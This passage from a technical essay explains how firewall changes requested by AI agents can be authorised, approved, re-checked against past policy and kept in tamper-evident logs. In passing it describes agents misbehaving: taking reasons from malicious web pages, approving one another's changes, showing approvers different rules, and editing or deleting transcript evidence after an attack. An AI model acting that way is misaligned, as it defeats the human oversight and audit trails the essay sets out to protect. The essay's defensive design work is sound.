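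A payment is also easier to display than a firewall rule. The payer can see most of what matters from the amount and the payee, whereas the effect of Dana's rule depends on the other 41 rules. A useful screen would show that the range contains 65,536 addresses and includes the guest Wi-Fi, which only rule 31 blocks. The gateway should generate this description itself and show the agent's reasons separately, because the agent may have taken those reasons from a malicious web page.

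### When permission passes from agent to agent

Dana might give a firewall change to the operations agent, which hands the network part to a specialised sub-agent. A record that names only Dana or only the sub-agent leaves out the rest of that chain. With OAuth's token exchange, an agent can swap its token for a new one that keeps Dana as the subject, names the sub-agent as the current actor and lists the operations agent as an earlier actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, so a gateway may base its decision only on the subject and the current actor, but an auditor can still read the whole chain.

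South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation between them. The delegation token states what the agent may do for the user. Each further step should keep the same permissions or reduce them:

$$P_{\text{sub-agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{agent}} \subseteq P_{\text{Dana}}$$

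The authorisation server has to check this at every exchange, because the agent chooses what to request. Within the firewall's management software, the request may pass through several smaller services. Kasselman and colleagues recommend giving those services a short-lived transaction token instead of the agent's own token. The transaction token is valid only for one transaction, and the details of that transaction can't be changed, so a thief who finds the token in a crash report can't use it to open a different port.

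Even when each step in the chain narrows the permissions passed on, an agent can gain new ones as it works. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes an authorised call that returns a new resource or account. If the sub-agent is allowed to create a temporary maintenance account and receives its password, it gains permissions that nobody in the chain passed on. The gateway should treat the first use of that account as a new request.

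Agents can also undermine approval by approving one another's changes. Jing cites an industry analysis that makes this point about separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. If an agent's service account is in the network team's group, a policy that requires approval from "a member of the network team" will accept that agent's approval. The policy should require approval from a signed-in person, and the authorisation server should not enrol agents as approvers. Zhao's sample policy likewise excludes grants that an agent obtained for itself.

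### Second approvers, withdrawals and emergencies

Version 13 of the company's policy requires two approvers. Both must sign the same action digest, pre-state digest and policy digest. Otherwise the agent could show Dana a narrow rule and her colleague a wide one, then present their signatures as agreement. The gateway must also count people rather than accounts, since Dana may have both an ordinary and an administrator's account. If Dana set the agent's task herself, the record should include that fact, because she is then approving her own request.

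If Dana withdraws her approval at 14:04 but the gateway checks only her token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the token until 14:32. Checking the token with the authorisation server each time avoids this, but makes every change depend on that server. Kasselman and colleagues also describe a system of signals that notify other services of a revoked session or a disabled user, and they forbid services from using stored permissions once such a signal arrives. If someone withdraws an approval just as the change executes, the system still needs to reach one definite result. Wu and colleagues ran 100 such races in their test system, and each ended in a valid final state.

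Withdrawing an approval after the change has been made doesn't undo the change or make it unauthorised. The server should therefore keep the approval and record when it was withdrawn. If the server deletes the approval instead, an auditor will later find a change with no record that it was permitted.

Companies also need a way to act when the database is under attack and the second approver is unavailable. An emergency grant might give one on-call engineer 15 minutes to close ports or restore a known rule set, and require a written reason and a review by someone else the next day. The decision record must label the grant as an emergency. If the system instead fills in the missing signature with a default value, the auditor can't tell an emergency from an ordinary change with two approvers.

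### One approval per change or one per batch

Wu and colleagues allow one exact action per grant and leave sets of actions to a future extension. This gives the auditor the clearest evidence, but an agent that makes 200 changes a day would send Dana 200 requests. At 20 seconds each, they would take her more than an hour, and she might soon stop reading them.

There are signs that this happens. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. These figures don't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which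 suggests that some had moved from approving each step to watching the work.

Slipping in requests that people ought to refuse would give better evidence of carelessness. Medical research has used this method to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers chose the right category in 82 per cent of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46 per cent when it was wrong. Reading an X-ray is a different task from approving a port, but Dana is in a similar position when a competent agent presents its hundredth reasonable request.

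Handing approvals to a language model doesn't solve the problem. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. They let 78.1 per cent of the dangerous operations through. One model treated the words "please execute this" alone as authorisation. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A fixed rule can safely make some routine decisions, but the record should then name the rule as the reason and leave the approver field empty.

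When the actions are known in advance, batching them reduces the number of requests and still ties the approval to each exact action. If the agent wants to add 40 rules, the approval service can show Dana all 40 and have her sign the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the rules' digests. For each rule, the gateway then checks a short proof that the rule was on her list. It must also mark each rule individually as used, or the agent could add the same rule twice. In Zhao's sample policy, a single grant can list several documents for one recipient. The European payment rules also allow batches, with a code specific to the total amount and the named payees.

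A standing grant covers changes that haven't been proposed yet. For example, Dana might permit the agent to open port 5432 to any block of 256 addresses inside 10.20.0.0/16 until 18:00. Each request would be small, but 256 of them could open the port to the whole range. A limit of ten blocks would cap the total at 2,560 addresses. The gateway can enforce such limits, and the auditor can verify that a change stayed within them, but the evidence shows only that Dana approved this kind of change, not that she saw this particular one.

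Individual approval makes the most sense for changes that are rare and could do serious harm, such as opening a production database to 65,536 addresses. For frequent changes that are easy to reverse, Dana probably gives more attention to a tight standing grant than to 200 separate requests, since she thinks about the limits only once. Limits on what the agent can reach matter at least as much as approvals. In Jing's tests, 30.8 per cent of attacks still succeeded with the policy gate and the check on approved bytes in place. Adding a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access on the machine, cut this to 7.7 per cent.

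As Zhao notes, an auditor can't tell from either kind of approval what the approver understood. Dana's signature shows that her key signed a particular set of fields. She may have believed that /16 meant 16 addresses, or touched the device just to dismiss the notification. The service can record how long the request was on her screen, and an approval of 40 rules after two seconds would be good evidence that she didn't read them. But fifty seconds could mean either that she read them carefully or that her phone lay on her desk while she finished a call.

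## How a past decision is re-checked against the policy then in force

The decision record for Dana's rule contains the verdict "allow". The gateway wrote that verdict itself, so the auditor can't yet tell whether version 12 really permitted the change. But the record also has digests of everything the verdict depended on, which lets her work it out again:

1. She verifies the record by recomputing its digest, 41b7…e0, and checking that the log still contains it.
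2. She fetches the policy by its digest, b94d…17, and hashes the text she receives. If a file called "version 12" has a different digest, it isn't the policy the record refers to.
3. She establishes from the policy's own signed history that this version was in force at 14:05 on 8 September.
4. She restores the recorded inputs: the requested rule, the 41 existing rules, Dana's approval, her team membership and the time of the decision. Each original has to match its digest.
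5. She runs the recorded version of the evaluator, the software that applies the policy, on these inputs.
6. She compares the new verdict with the recorded one.

With $p$ for the policy, $x$ for the inputs and $E_e$ for version $e$ of the evaluator, the test is whether the new verdict $v'$ equals the recorded verdict $v$:

$$v' = E_e(p, x), \qquad v' \overset{?}{=} v$$

In Cedar, a policy language developed at Amazon, the core of version 12 might look like this:

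```
permit(principal, action == Action::"open_port", resource)
when {
  context.network_team_approvers >= 1 &&
  context.minutes_since_approval >= 0 &&
  context.minutes_since_approval <= 30
};
```

The gateway fills in the number of approvers, counting only people who approved the exact rule. Version 13 requires 2 instead of 1. If the auditor works at 14:05 on 29 September, she could get three different results:

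| Policy | Inputs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 | As recorded | Allow |
| Version 13 | As recorded | Deny: only one approver |
| Version 12 | As of 29 September | Deny: the approval is 30,243 minutes old |

Only the run with version 12 and the recorded inputs answers the auditor's question. The run with version 13 shows what the company would decide today. Using version 12 with current inputs is an easy mistake, because the policy version is correct and her software may fill in the current time automatically.

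Checking against today's policy can also hide a violation. If version 13 had dropped the approval requirement for internal addresses, an unapproved change made on 8 September would now appear to comply.

### Establishing which version was in force

A policy digest identifies the text the gateway used, but that text may have been out of date. A gateway that still had version 9 loaded would record the digest of version 9, and the re-check would reproduce its verdict. The company therefore needs a signed history with an entry for each version:

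$$e_j = \big(j,\ H(p_j),\ \text{adopted by},\ t_j,\ H(e_{j-1})\big)$$

Version $j$ is in force from $t_j$ until $t_{j+1}$. Commit dates in an ordinary Git repository are a poor substitute for these times, because the person who commits a file can set its date, and the company may not adopt the new text until days later.

Gateways also don't all load a new policy version at the same moment. Suppose version 13, which requires two approvers, takes effect at 09:00 on 9 September. One gateway allows a change with a single approver at 09:10 because it doesn't fetch the new version until 09:20. Whether that change was permitted depends on whether the company had given its gateways a grace period. The policy history should record whether it had, or the two sides will argue about it afterwards.

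If the company writes new policy versions and decisions into the same hash chain, the auditor can go by their order instead of their timestamps. The policy in force is then the last one adopted before the decision.

The open-source tool gittuf already does this for Git repositories. Whenever someone moves a branch to a new commit, they add a signed entry with the branch name and the commit ID to a log inside the repository. The policy specifies whose keys may change which branches and files and how many people must agree. The policy is stored in the same repository, and changes to it are recorded in the same log. To verify the repository, gittuf goes through the log in order and checks each entry against the policy that applied at that point. If a developer leaves in June and the team removes her key, her commits from May still pass, but a new entry signed with that key fails.

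Someone with enough rights on the hosting service could move a branch without adding an entry, but the branch would then not match its latest entry. If the company keeps its firewall configuration in Git, gittuf can show that the right people changed the file, but not that a gateway applied the 30-minute rule.

The policy history also has to show who approved each version. Suppose an administrator installs a policy at 14:04 that permits everything, lets a change through at 14:05 and restores version 12 at 14:06. A re-check against the policy in force at 14:05 would confirm that the change was permitted. Only the history would show the fraud, because it records that the permissive policy lasted two minutes and had one signature. gittuf makes such a swap harder for one person by requiring people trusted under the old policy to sign any change to the policy's top-level keys.

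### Freezing the other inputs

Version 12 of the policy mentions the network team but doesn't list its members, so the auditor needs the authorisation server's signed statement of Dana's role rather than the current staff directory.

A policy may require a ticket with the status "approved", but somebody closes the ticket once the work is done. If an auditor re-checks the decision three weeks later using the ticket's current status, the check fails even though the change followed the process exactly. The gateway should therefore store the status it received at the time of the decision, preferably with the ticketing system's signature.

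Risk scores are harder to recover. Some companies have a service that scores each request using recent logins, reports of attacks and similar signals. The signals and the scoring formula keep changing, so even the vendor may be unable to reproduce the September score. A company that wants to question the score later needs to record it, along with the version of the scoring software and the signals it used.

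The policy should also specify when the time limit is checked. If Dana approves a change at 14:02:00, the gateway decides at 14:31:59 and the command reaches the firewall at 14:32:01, the change is within the 30-minute limit when the gateway decides but outside it when the command arrives.

Finally, updating the evaluator's software can change the result. The new version might treat a missing field as an error where the old one treated it as zero. The company should keep a copy of the version used for the original decision and put its digest in the record.

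Running the old program also repeats its old bugs. If a fault made the evaluator ignore the number of approvers, the re-check would return the same "allow". If the developers have since fixed a bug that could have affected the decision, the auditor should also run the corrected version. If the two versions give different results, the gateway acted on its software's decision, but the text of the policy did not permit the change.

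### What policy engines record

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine that runs beside other software and answers its requests for decisions. It can send a log entry for each decision to a server. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, part of its documentation, an entry includes:

- a unique decision number
- the name of the rule queried
- the input and the result
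- the time
- the revision of the "bundle", the package from which OPA loaded the policy

The sample entry also shows OPA's own version number.

OPA policies can call functions whose results vary, such as one that reads the clock or fetches a web page. An entry can include a cache of these calls, with the input and output of each, intended for debugging and replay. If version 12 read the clock itself, the auditor would use the cached time, 14:05 on 8 September.

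These entries would give her most of what she needs, but they have gaps. The revision is a label, and the documented fields include neither a digest of the policy nor a signature on the entry. There is also no field for data that an administrator has loaded into OPA separately from the bundle, such as a list of team members. If an entry is too large, OPA drops the replay cache and sends the rest, so an entry that otherwise looks normal can lack the values needed for a re-check.

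Operators can configure OPA to erase or overwrite sensitive fields before it sends an entry. The entry lists the affected fields, so the auditor can see that something is missing. She gets no such indication when a "drop" rule removes an entire entry or when OPA discards entries because they exceed a rate limit. One example in the documentation drops the entries for all allowed requests of a certain kind, which saves space but would remove the record of Dana's change. OPA also sends its entries in periodic batches, so a crash can destroy entries for decisions that have already taken effect.

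This is acceptable in a tool meant for monitoring and debugging, but a company that uses OPA in its gateway should have the gateway write its own decision record before the change runs. That record should include OPA's decision number and a digest of the whole bundle.

Cedar decisions are easier to re-check because Cedar policies can't read the clock or contact other systems, so the result depends only on the policies, the request and the data about people and resources that the application passes in. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* also cites work in which Cedar's developers used machine-checked proofs to establish properties of the engine.

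Cedar is a library and keeps no log. It returns the verdict, the names of the policies that determined it, and any errors. The application has to store these together with the inputs.

The errors matter because Cedar skips any policy it can't evaluate, for instance when a field is missing. If the company had a rule forbidding changes that expose the guest Wi-Fi, and the gateway left out the field the rule reads, Cedar would ignore the rule and allow the change. A record with only the verdict "allow" wouldn't show that the rule had been skipped. Cedar can catch most such mistakes beforehand by checking policies against a description of the expected data.

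### Keeping the proof as well as the verdict

An auditor who reruns the evaluator has to trust it. She would have to trust less software if the gateway had also stored a formal proof that the policy permitted the request.

The idea goes back to *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999), which describes a framework for distributed systems built on a very expressive logic. No procedure can decide every question in that logic, but checking a finished proof is simple, so anyone making a request has to supply a proof with it. In the firewall case, the agent would have to prove that the policy permits its rule, and the gateway would only check the proof.

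Vaughan, Jia and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence-based Audit*, proposed using such proofs for auditing. Their logic, AURA, comes with a guarantee about programs that nobody trusts. If a program passes an automatic check of its data types and reaches resources only through a suitable interface, it must obey the policy and create proofs that an auditor can use. For Dana's rule, with action digest $a$, the proof might be:

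$$\frac{\text{directory says } \mathrm{member}(\text{Dana}, \text{network}) \qquad \text{Dana says } \mathrm{approve}(a) \qquad 0 \le 3 \le 30}{\mathrm{permit}(a)}$$

The line represents the rule in version 12, under which the conclusion below the line follows from the facts above it. The directory's and Dana's signatures support the first two facts, and the 3 minutes come from the recorded times.

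According to the *Evidence-based Audit, Technical Appendix* (2008), proofs reduce the trusted computing base, the part of a system that must work correctly for the result to be reliable. The auditor still has to trust the signing keys and the proof checker, but the checker is a much smaller program than a policy engine.

According to the appendix, logged proofs can also help to detect flaws in a policy. Suppose version 12 did not require approval to come before the change. A change made at 14:05 and approved at 14:10 would then be permitted, because the time from approval to change is minus 5 minutes, which is less than 30. The verdict would show only "allow", but the proof would contain the line $-5 \le 30$, which should make a reader suspicious.

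### When part of the log is missing

A proof needs every fact it relies on, but real logs are incomplete. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes how to check as much of a policy as possible with the facts in the log. Each basic statement is true, false or unknown, and an algorithm called reduce replaces the known statements with their values. The result is a "residual policy" that contains only the parts still to be checked.

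Take version 12 with three conditions. $M$ means that Dana was in the network team, $A$ that she approved the exact rule and $T$ that she did so within the 30 minutes. Suppose the log $L$ confirms $A$ and $T$, but the membership record is missing. Writing $\top$ for true and $\bot$ for false, the algorithm gives:

$$\mathrm{reduce}(L,\ M \wedge A \wedge T) = M \wedge \top \wedge \top = M$$

The auditor now knows that everything depends on Dana's membership. If she finds an old copy of the staff directory, she can run the algorithm on $M$ alone without repeating the rest. If the approval had been 31 minutes old, $T$ would be false:

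$$\mathrm{reduce}(L,\ M \wedge A \wedge T) = M \wedge \top \wedge \bot = \bot$$

In that case the policy refused the change whatever team Dana was in, so the missing record makes no difference.

Garg and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a log may be incomplete, and each has a counterpart at the firewall:

- A condition calls for human judgement, such as an "urgent business need".
- A condition concerns the future, such as the review due the day after an emergency change.
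- Another system has the information, as with the staff directory.
- The log may not show every relevant moment in the past, so nobody can be sure that Dana's approval remained valid throughout the three minutes.

For policies without quantifiers like "every" and "some", the algorithm just makes the replacement shown above. Quantifiers are harder because a rule about "every message" covers infinitely many possible messages. Garg and colleagues restrict how policies may use quantifiers so that only finitely many cases matter. They prove that the algorithm always finishes and that the residual policy gives the same answer as the original on any later, fuller log.

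*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) applies the method to HIPAA, the US law on health information. It estimates that a computer could settle every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses about passing on information, and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. The remaining 43 clauses depend more on people's beliefs or purposes. The paper also reports that its implementation was fast enough for practical use on simulated logs. A computer should be able to settle a larger share of the conditions in a firewall policy, since most of them concern addresses, times and signatures.

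The method assumes that a log can fill in unknown values but can't change a fact already known to be true or false. If an auditor later discovers that a record was forged, this assumption fails and she has to start again from the original policy.

Missing information is especially problematic when a condition requires that something did not happen. To show that nobody withdrew Dana's approval, the auditor would need a complete record of withdrawals. The check is much easier if the policy requires the gateway to query the authorisation server and receive the response "not withdrawn", because the gateway can store that response. Similarly, version 13 should require the gateway to have received two approvals, so that an auditor doesn't have to wonder whether a second approval exists elsewhere.

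### Recent designs for agents

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system that collects its facts in this form from the start. When an agent wants to take a high-risk action, a central hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required. The agent gets this evidence from independent services, which each sign the facts they have checked, together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks the signatures and identifiers, rejects the request if anything is missing or out of date, and otherwise applies a Cedar policy to the facts.

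Before new software is released, for example, the testing service must attest that the tests passed and covered at least 80 per cent of the code, the review service must attest that two people approved, and the security scanner must attest that it found no serious weaknesses. For the firewall, the staff directory could attest Dana's membership in the same way. The agent carries these statements to the hub but can't forge them, because it doesn't have the services' keys.

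Anyone with access to the log can later check the signatures and identifiers and evaluate the policy again. Because the statements expire quickly, an auditor must compare their expiry times with the time of the decision, or she will reject all of them. The hub looks up each service's public key by the service's name. If the directory has replaced its key since September, its old statement will fail the signature check unless the company has kept the old key and a record of when it was valid.

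Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a signature shows only that a service made a statement, not that the statement was true. The facts can also change between the check and the action, although the expiry time limits that interval. The paper presents a proof of concept and reports no measurements.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, from May 2026, lets an agent act only if the required evidence exists, and treats missing evidence as "an authorization failure" rather than "an observability gap". The system records the proposed change, the relevant state, the policy, the risk and the limits on what the agent may do. Several independent evaluators vote on this record, and the system then issues a temporary permission that can't exceed those limits. The log keeps every vote, so an auditor can see whether an evaluator objected.

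In a simulation with 10,000 requests, auditors using the researchers' records could reconstruct how the system had reached its decision in 9,991 cases without piecing separate logs together. They could do so in 2,300 cases with ordinary access rights and standard audit logs, and in 5,870 when a policy check was added. The nine failures came from outside receipts that the researchers had deliberately removed. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the researchers designed both the records and the test. Reconstructing a decision also doesn't show that it was correct. The typical record took up 11.2 kilobytes, so 200 changes a day would need less than a gigabyte of storage a year.

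### Checks made by a language model

These methods all rely on an evaluator that gives the same verdict for the same inputs. Suppose the company adds a language model that reads the agent's justification and labels each request "routine" or "suspicious", and the policy refuses suspicious requests. If the auditor reruns the model and gets "suspicious", she learns very little about its answer on 8 September. It might have answered "routine" then, since repeated runs of one case often give different answers, as they did in Jing's tests.

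The company should therefore treat the label as an input, like a risk score. The auditor takes "routine" from the record and checks that the policy permits a routine request with one approval, which is a reproducible check. She could also run the model a hundred times to find out how reliable its labels are, but that wouldn't show whether the policy permitted this decision.

Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance*, build this distinction into a record format. Their Internet-Draft, which expired on 19 September 2026, concerns text that passes through several agents and filters. Each step signs a digest of what it received and a digest of what it produced:

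$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk_i,\ H(\text{entry with } H(\text{in}_i),\ H(\text{out}_i))\big), \qquad H(\text{out}_i) = H(\text{in}_{i+1})$$

If a step follows fixed rules, its entry also contains a digest of those rules. An auditor can apply the rules to the stored input and compare the result with the recorded output. In the draft's example, a filter lowers a ticket's priority from "critical" to "medium" because it exceeds a limit, and anyone with the rule can reproduce that change. If an AI model performed the step, the auditor can only verify the signature and check that each step's output is the next step's input.

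This is enough for some disputes. Krishnan and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a harmful instruction, a filter that misses it and a second agent that carries it out. The first agent's operator then claims that the filter must have inserted the instruction. The first agent's signature on the digest of its output refutes this, provided someone has kept the text itself.

For the firewall, the service that runs the model should sign the complete input, the label, the model's version and its settings. If the harness signed them instead, it could invent a label. The service's signature still shows only what the service reported, not that the model produced it. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model computed a particular answer, but IETF's *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another draft, estimates that generating one takes minutes to hours for each answer, so a signature is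 the practical choice for now.

### Confirmed, contradicted or undecidable

Re-checking a single action has three possible outcomes. The verdict is confirmed if all necessary records are present and valid, the policy was in force and the evaluator reaches the recorded verdict again. It is contradicted if the records show that the policy in force required a different verdict. It is undecidable if a required record is missing or unresolved and the answer depends on it. Re-checking actions one by one is not enough to establish a claim about many actions, such as "no agent ever opened a port without approval".

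| What the auditor finds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Version 12 was in force and permits the rule | Confirmed |
| The gateway refused a request, and the policy in force also refuses it | Confirmed |
| The gateway allowed the rule under version 9, but version 12 was in force and refuses it | Contradicted |
| Dana's membership record is missing | Undecidable |
| Her membership record is missing, and her approval was 31 minutes old | Contradicted |
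| The policy text for digest b94d…17 is gone | Undecidable |
| Two directory records disagree about her team | Undecidable until someone resolves the conflict |

The re-check covers only the gateway's decision. To find out whether the firewall did what the gateway allowed, the auditor compares the approved rule with the command and result in the outcome record.

Treating missing evidence as an authorisation failure is sensible at 14:05, when the gateway can refuse the change and ask for the missing record. Three weeks later, it can be misleading. If the company's archive has since lost the record that Dana was in the network team, a re-check would label the change unauthorised even though she was in the team that day.

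But if an undecidable result never had consequences, a company that had broken its rules would benefit from losing the evidence. A contract or an internal rule can address this by holding the company responsible for missing records it had a duty to keep. The auditor would then report that the decision is undecidable and that the company broke its duty to keep records. She should not conclude from the missing records that nobody approved the change.

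### Whether the policy was right

A confirmed verdict does not show that the company should have opened the port. Version 12 let one person expose a production database to 65,536 addresses, which may have been unwise from the start. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves the correctness of a policy to the organisation that writes it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* likewise says that an approval holds only for the recorded inputs, and warns that a proof can accurately record the wrong basis for a decision if the information about the system was out of date.

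These questions concern different people. If the gateway allowed something that version 12 prohibited, the fault lies with the gateway or whoever ran it. If version 12 was too lax, the people who wrote it are responsible, and it would be unfair to blame Dana for following it. If an audit report states only that "the change was improper", the company can't tell whether to fix its software or its rules.

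The old records can also help improve the rules. Before adopting version 13, the company could have run it on the past year's decisions to see which changes it would have refused. Such a run tests the new policy but does not show whether the earlier changes were proper. It will probably overstate the number of refusals, because under version 13 the agent would have asked for a second approval and often received it.

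## How records are linked so that later changes show

A re-check is reliable only if the auditor has the records as the gateway wrote them on 8 September. A person or an AI agent could easily edit them in the following three weeks. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators documented attempts to edit or delete transcript evidence, as Brömme (2026) recounts in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*.

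### Four records in a chain

Suppose the company's log contains four invented records:

- $r_1$: decision to allow Dana's rule, 14:05:06
- $r_2$: outcome, rule 218 added, 14:05:07
- $r_3$: refusal of a request to open port 22, 14:20
- $r_4$: decision to allow a change to a name server, 14:40

The gateway chains them as before, starting from a fixed value $h_0$:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

It stores $h_1$ to $h_4$ beside the records. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares her results with the stored digests. If someone has tampered with the records but not with the digests, she finds a mismatch:

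| Change | What the auditor computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit $r_2$ into $r_2'$ | $H(h_1 \,\|\, r_2')$ | Differs from $h_2$ |
| Delete $r_3$ and $h_3$ | $H(h_2 \,\|\, r_4)$ | Differs from $h_4$ |
| Swap $r_2$ and $r_3$ | $H(h_1 \,\|\, r_3)$ | Matches neither $h_2$ nor $h_3$ |

A more careful culprit would edit $r_2$ and replace $h_2$ with the correct digest of the edited record. The mismatch then moves to $h_3$, which the gateway had computed from the old $h_2$. To remove the mismatch, the culprit has to replace every later digest as well.

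### What a bare chain misses

Someone can cut off the end of the log without recalculating anything. If they remove $r_4$ and $h_4$, the other three records still pass every check. As Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) explain in *BioFirewall*, which describes a screening system for genome-editing plans, every shortened version of a valid chain is also valid. The auditor therefore can't distinguish a cut log from one that has fewer entries. To address this, their software lets the auditor supply the latest digest and the number of entries from a separate source. If the auditor had noted "4 entries, $h_4$" before the cut, the check would reveal the missing record.

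The chain also doesn't stop an administrator from putting another approver's name into $r_1$ and recomputing all four digests. Recomputing the digests for even a million short records would take only seconds.

A fork is harder to notice because nobody has to alter an existing record. After $r_2$, the company could continue the log in two ways, one with the refusal at 14:20 and one without. It could then show one version to the auditor and the other to its insurer. Each version is valid by itself, so neither reader can discover the fork from their own copy.

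### Keyed codes, evolving keys and signatures

A secret key prevents an outsider from recomputing the chain. Each record then gets a message authentication code that covers its number $i$, its content and the previous code:

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}(K,\ i \,\|\, r_i \,\|\, t_{i-1})$$

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested such a chain on a log of human decisions about halted AI agents. The test consisted of 500 tampering attempts on logs of ten entries, with 100 attempts of each of these kinds:

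- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an entry's code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and copying the forgery into the second entry

The verifier detected all 500 attempts. This result assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key $K$, as Fernandez states when explaining the last kind of attack. Someone with the key could change any entry and recompute all the later codes, and the verifier would accept the log. The company that runs the log normally has the key, so the test doesn't show that the log is protected against a dishonest operator. No attempt removed the tenth entry, although the remaining nine would have formed a valid chain. Repeating each attack a hundred times adds little evidence, because a code computed without the key almost never matches.

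An intruder who takes over the gateway also gets the key. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a remedy in 1999, and Bindschaedler and colleagues base the limits of their own guarantees on that work. The remedy works like the sealed journals of Linux systems, except that the gateway changes its key after every record instead of every 15 minutes. In simplified form:

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}(A_i, h_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = H(\text{"next"} \,\|\, A_i), \qquad \text{then erase } A_i$$

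A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key $A_1$ for later checks. An intruder who breaks into the gateway at 14:07 finds only $A_3$ there, so they cannot edit the records of Dana's change without being detected.

Cryptographers call this forward integrity. It protects what the gateway wrote before the break-in, but not what it writes afterwards. The intruder can still delete $r_2$. They can't write a substitute without $A_2$, and continuing with $A_3$ would leave a visible gap, but they could end the log after $r_1$. If the gateway normally writes a "still running" entry every minute, the missing entries would look suspicious. The protection also requires that no copies of the old keys remain. A nightly backup of the gateway's memory that contains $A_1$ would undo it.

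Forward integrity suits an honest company that suffers a break-in, but a dishonest company can keep a copy of $A_1$. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* therefore assumes that the party writing the log is untrustworthy from the beginning and has to prove its good behaviour to outsiders.

Signatures are more useful than keyed codes for that purpose, because outsiders can check them without being able to forge them. The company signs the number of records and the latest digest:

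$$\sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\ n \,\|\, h_n)$$

One signature covers all $n$ records because $h_n$ depends on each of them. If the auditor and the insurer compare signatures and find two valid ones for the same $n$ with different digests, they have proof of a fork that the company can't plausibly explain away.

Signing every record slows logging. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core when it signed after every event, and 10,500 when another machine did the signing. Signing therefore took up roughly five-sixths of the time, although modern processors and signature schemes are much faster than those of 2009. Signing once a second instead of once per record makes the slowdown negligible, but leaves the newest records unsigned for up to a second.

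### Proofs from a history tree

In practice, the auditor and the insurer will rarely hold signatures for the same $n$. The auditor might have one from the sixth record and the insurer one from the eighth. With a chain, they must go through every record in between to find out whether both signatures belong to the same log. Checking a single old record against a recent signature is just as laborious. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the evidence for one randomly chosen event at 800 megabytes with a chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree.

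Their history tree is a Merkle tree that grows from left to right as records arrive. Its digests start from a 0 for records and a 1 for inner nodes, as in the tree of firewall settings. For eight records, it looks like this:

```
                    root
              /              \
          n1-4                n5-8
         /    \              /    \
      n12      n34        n56      n78
      / \      / \        / \      / \
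    l1   l2  l3   l4    l5   l6  l7   l8
```

Suppose the auditor has $r_6$ and a signed root, and wants to know whether the root covers this record. The company sends an inclusion proof with three digests: $\ell_5$, $n_{78}$ and $n_{1\text{-}4}$. She then works upwards:

1. $\ell_6 = H(0 \,\|\, r_6)$
2. $n_{56} = H(1 \,\|\, \ell_5 \,\|\, \ell_6)$
3. $n_{5\text{-}8} = H(1 \,\|\, n_{56} \,\|\, n_{78})$
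4. $\text{root} = H(1 \,\|\, n_{1\text{-}4} \,\|\, n_{5\text{-}8})$

If the result equals the signed root, $r_6$ was the sixth record in the log. If the company had changed even one character of that record, it would have to break the hash function to find three digests that lead from the altered record to the same root. The proof is 96 bytes long and reveals none of the other seven records.

Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof. A million records need

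$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20 \text{ digests}, \qquad 20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains the whole of an older one. The auditor's signature covers six records and the insurer's eight. The company sends $n_{1\text{-}4}$, $n_{56}$ and $n_{78}$, from which they compute both roots:

$$\text{root}_6 = H(1 \,\|\, n_{1\text{-}4} \,\|\, n_{56}), \qquad \text{root}_8 = H\big(1 \,\|\, n_{1\text{-}4} \,\|\, H(1 \,\|\, n_{56} \,\|\, n_{78})\big)$$

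Because $n_{1\text{-}4}$ and $n_{56}$ occur in both formulas, the first six records must be the same in both versions. If the company had forked the log after $r_2$, no set of digests could produce both signed roots. These proofs also grow with the logarithm of the log's length, so comparing two versions of a very long log takes little computation.

Crosby and Wallach also use the tree for searches. For instance, each node could store the number of records below it that concern the production firewall, and its parent's digest would cover that number. An auditor who asks for all firewall changes follows every branch with a count above zero and can tell if the company has withheld a record. A false count goes undetected until someone inspects the branch, so occasional random checks are necessary.

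The best-known use of history trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, now specified in RFC 9162. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, summarises a formal analysis showing that a log's operator can't show inconsistent versions of the log undetected, and that nobody can fabricate evidence against an honest operator. If an operator promises to include an entry and doesn't, anyone who holds the promise can prove it.

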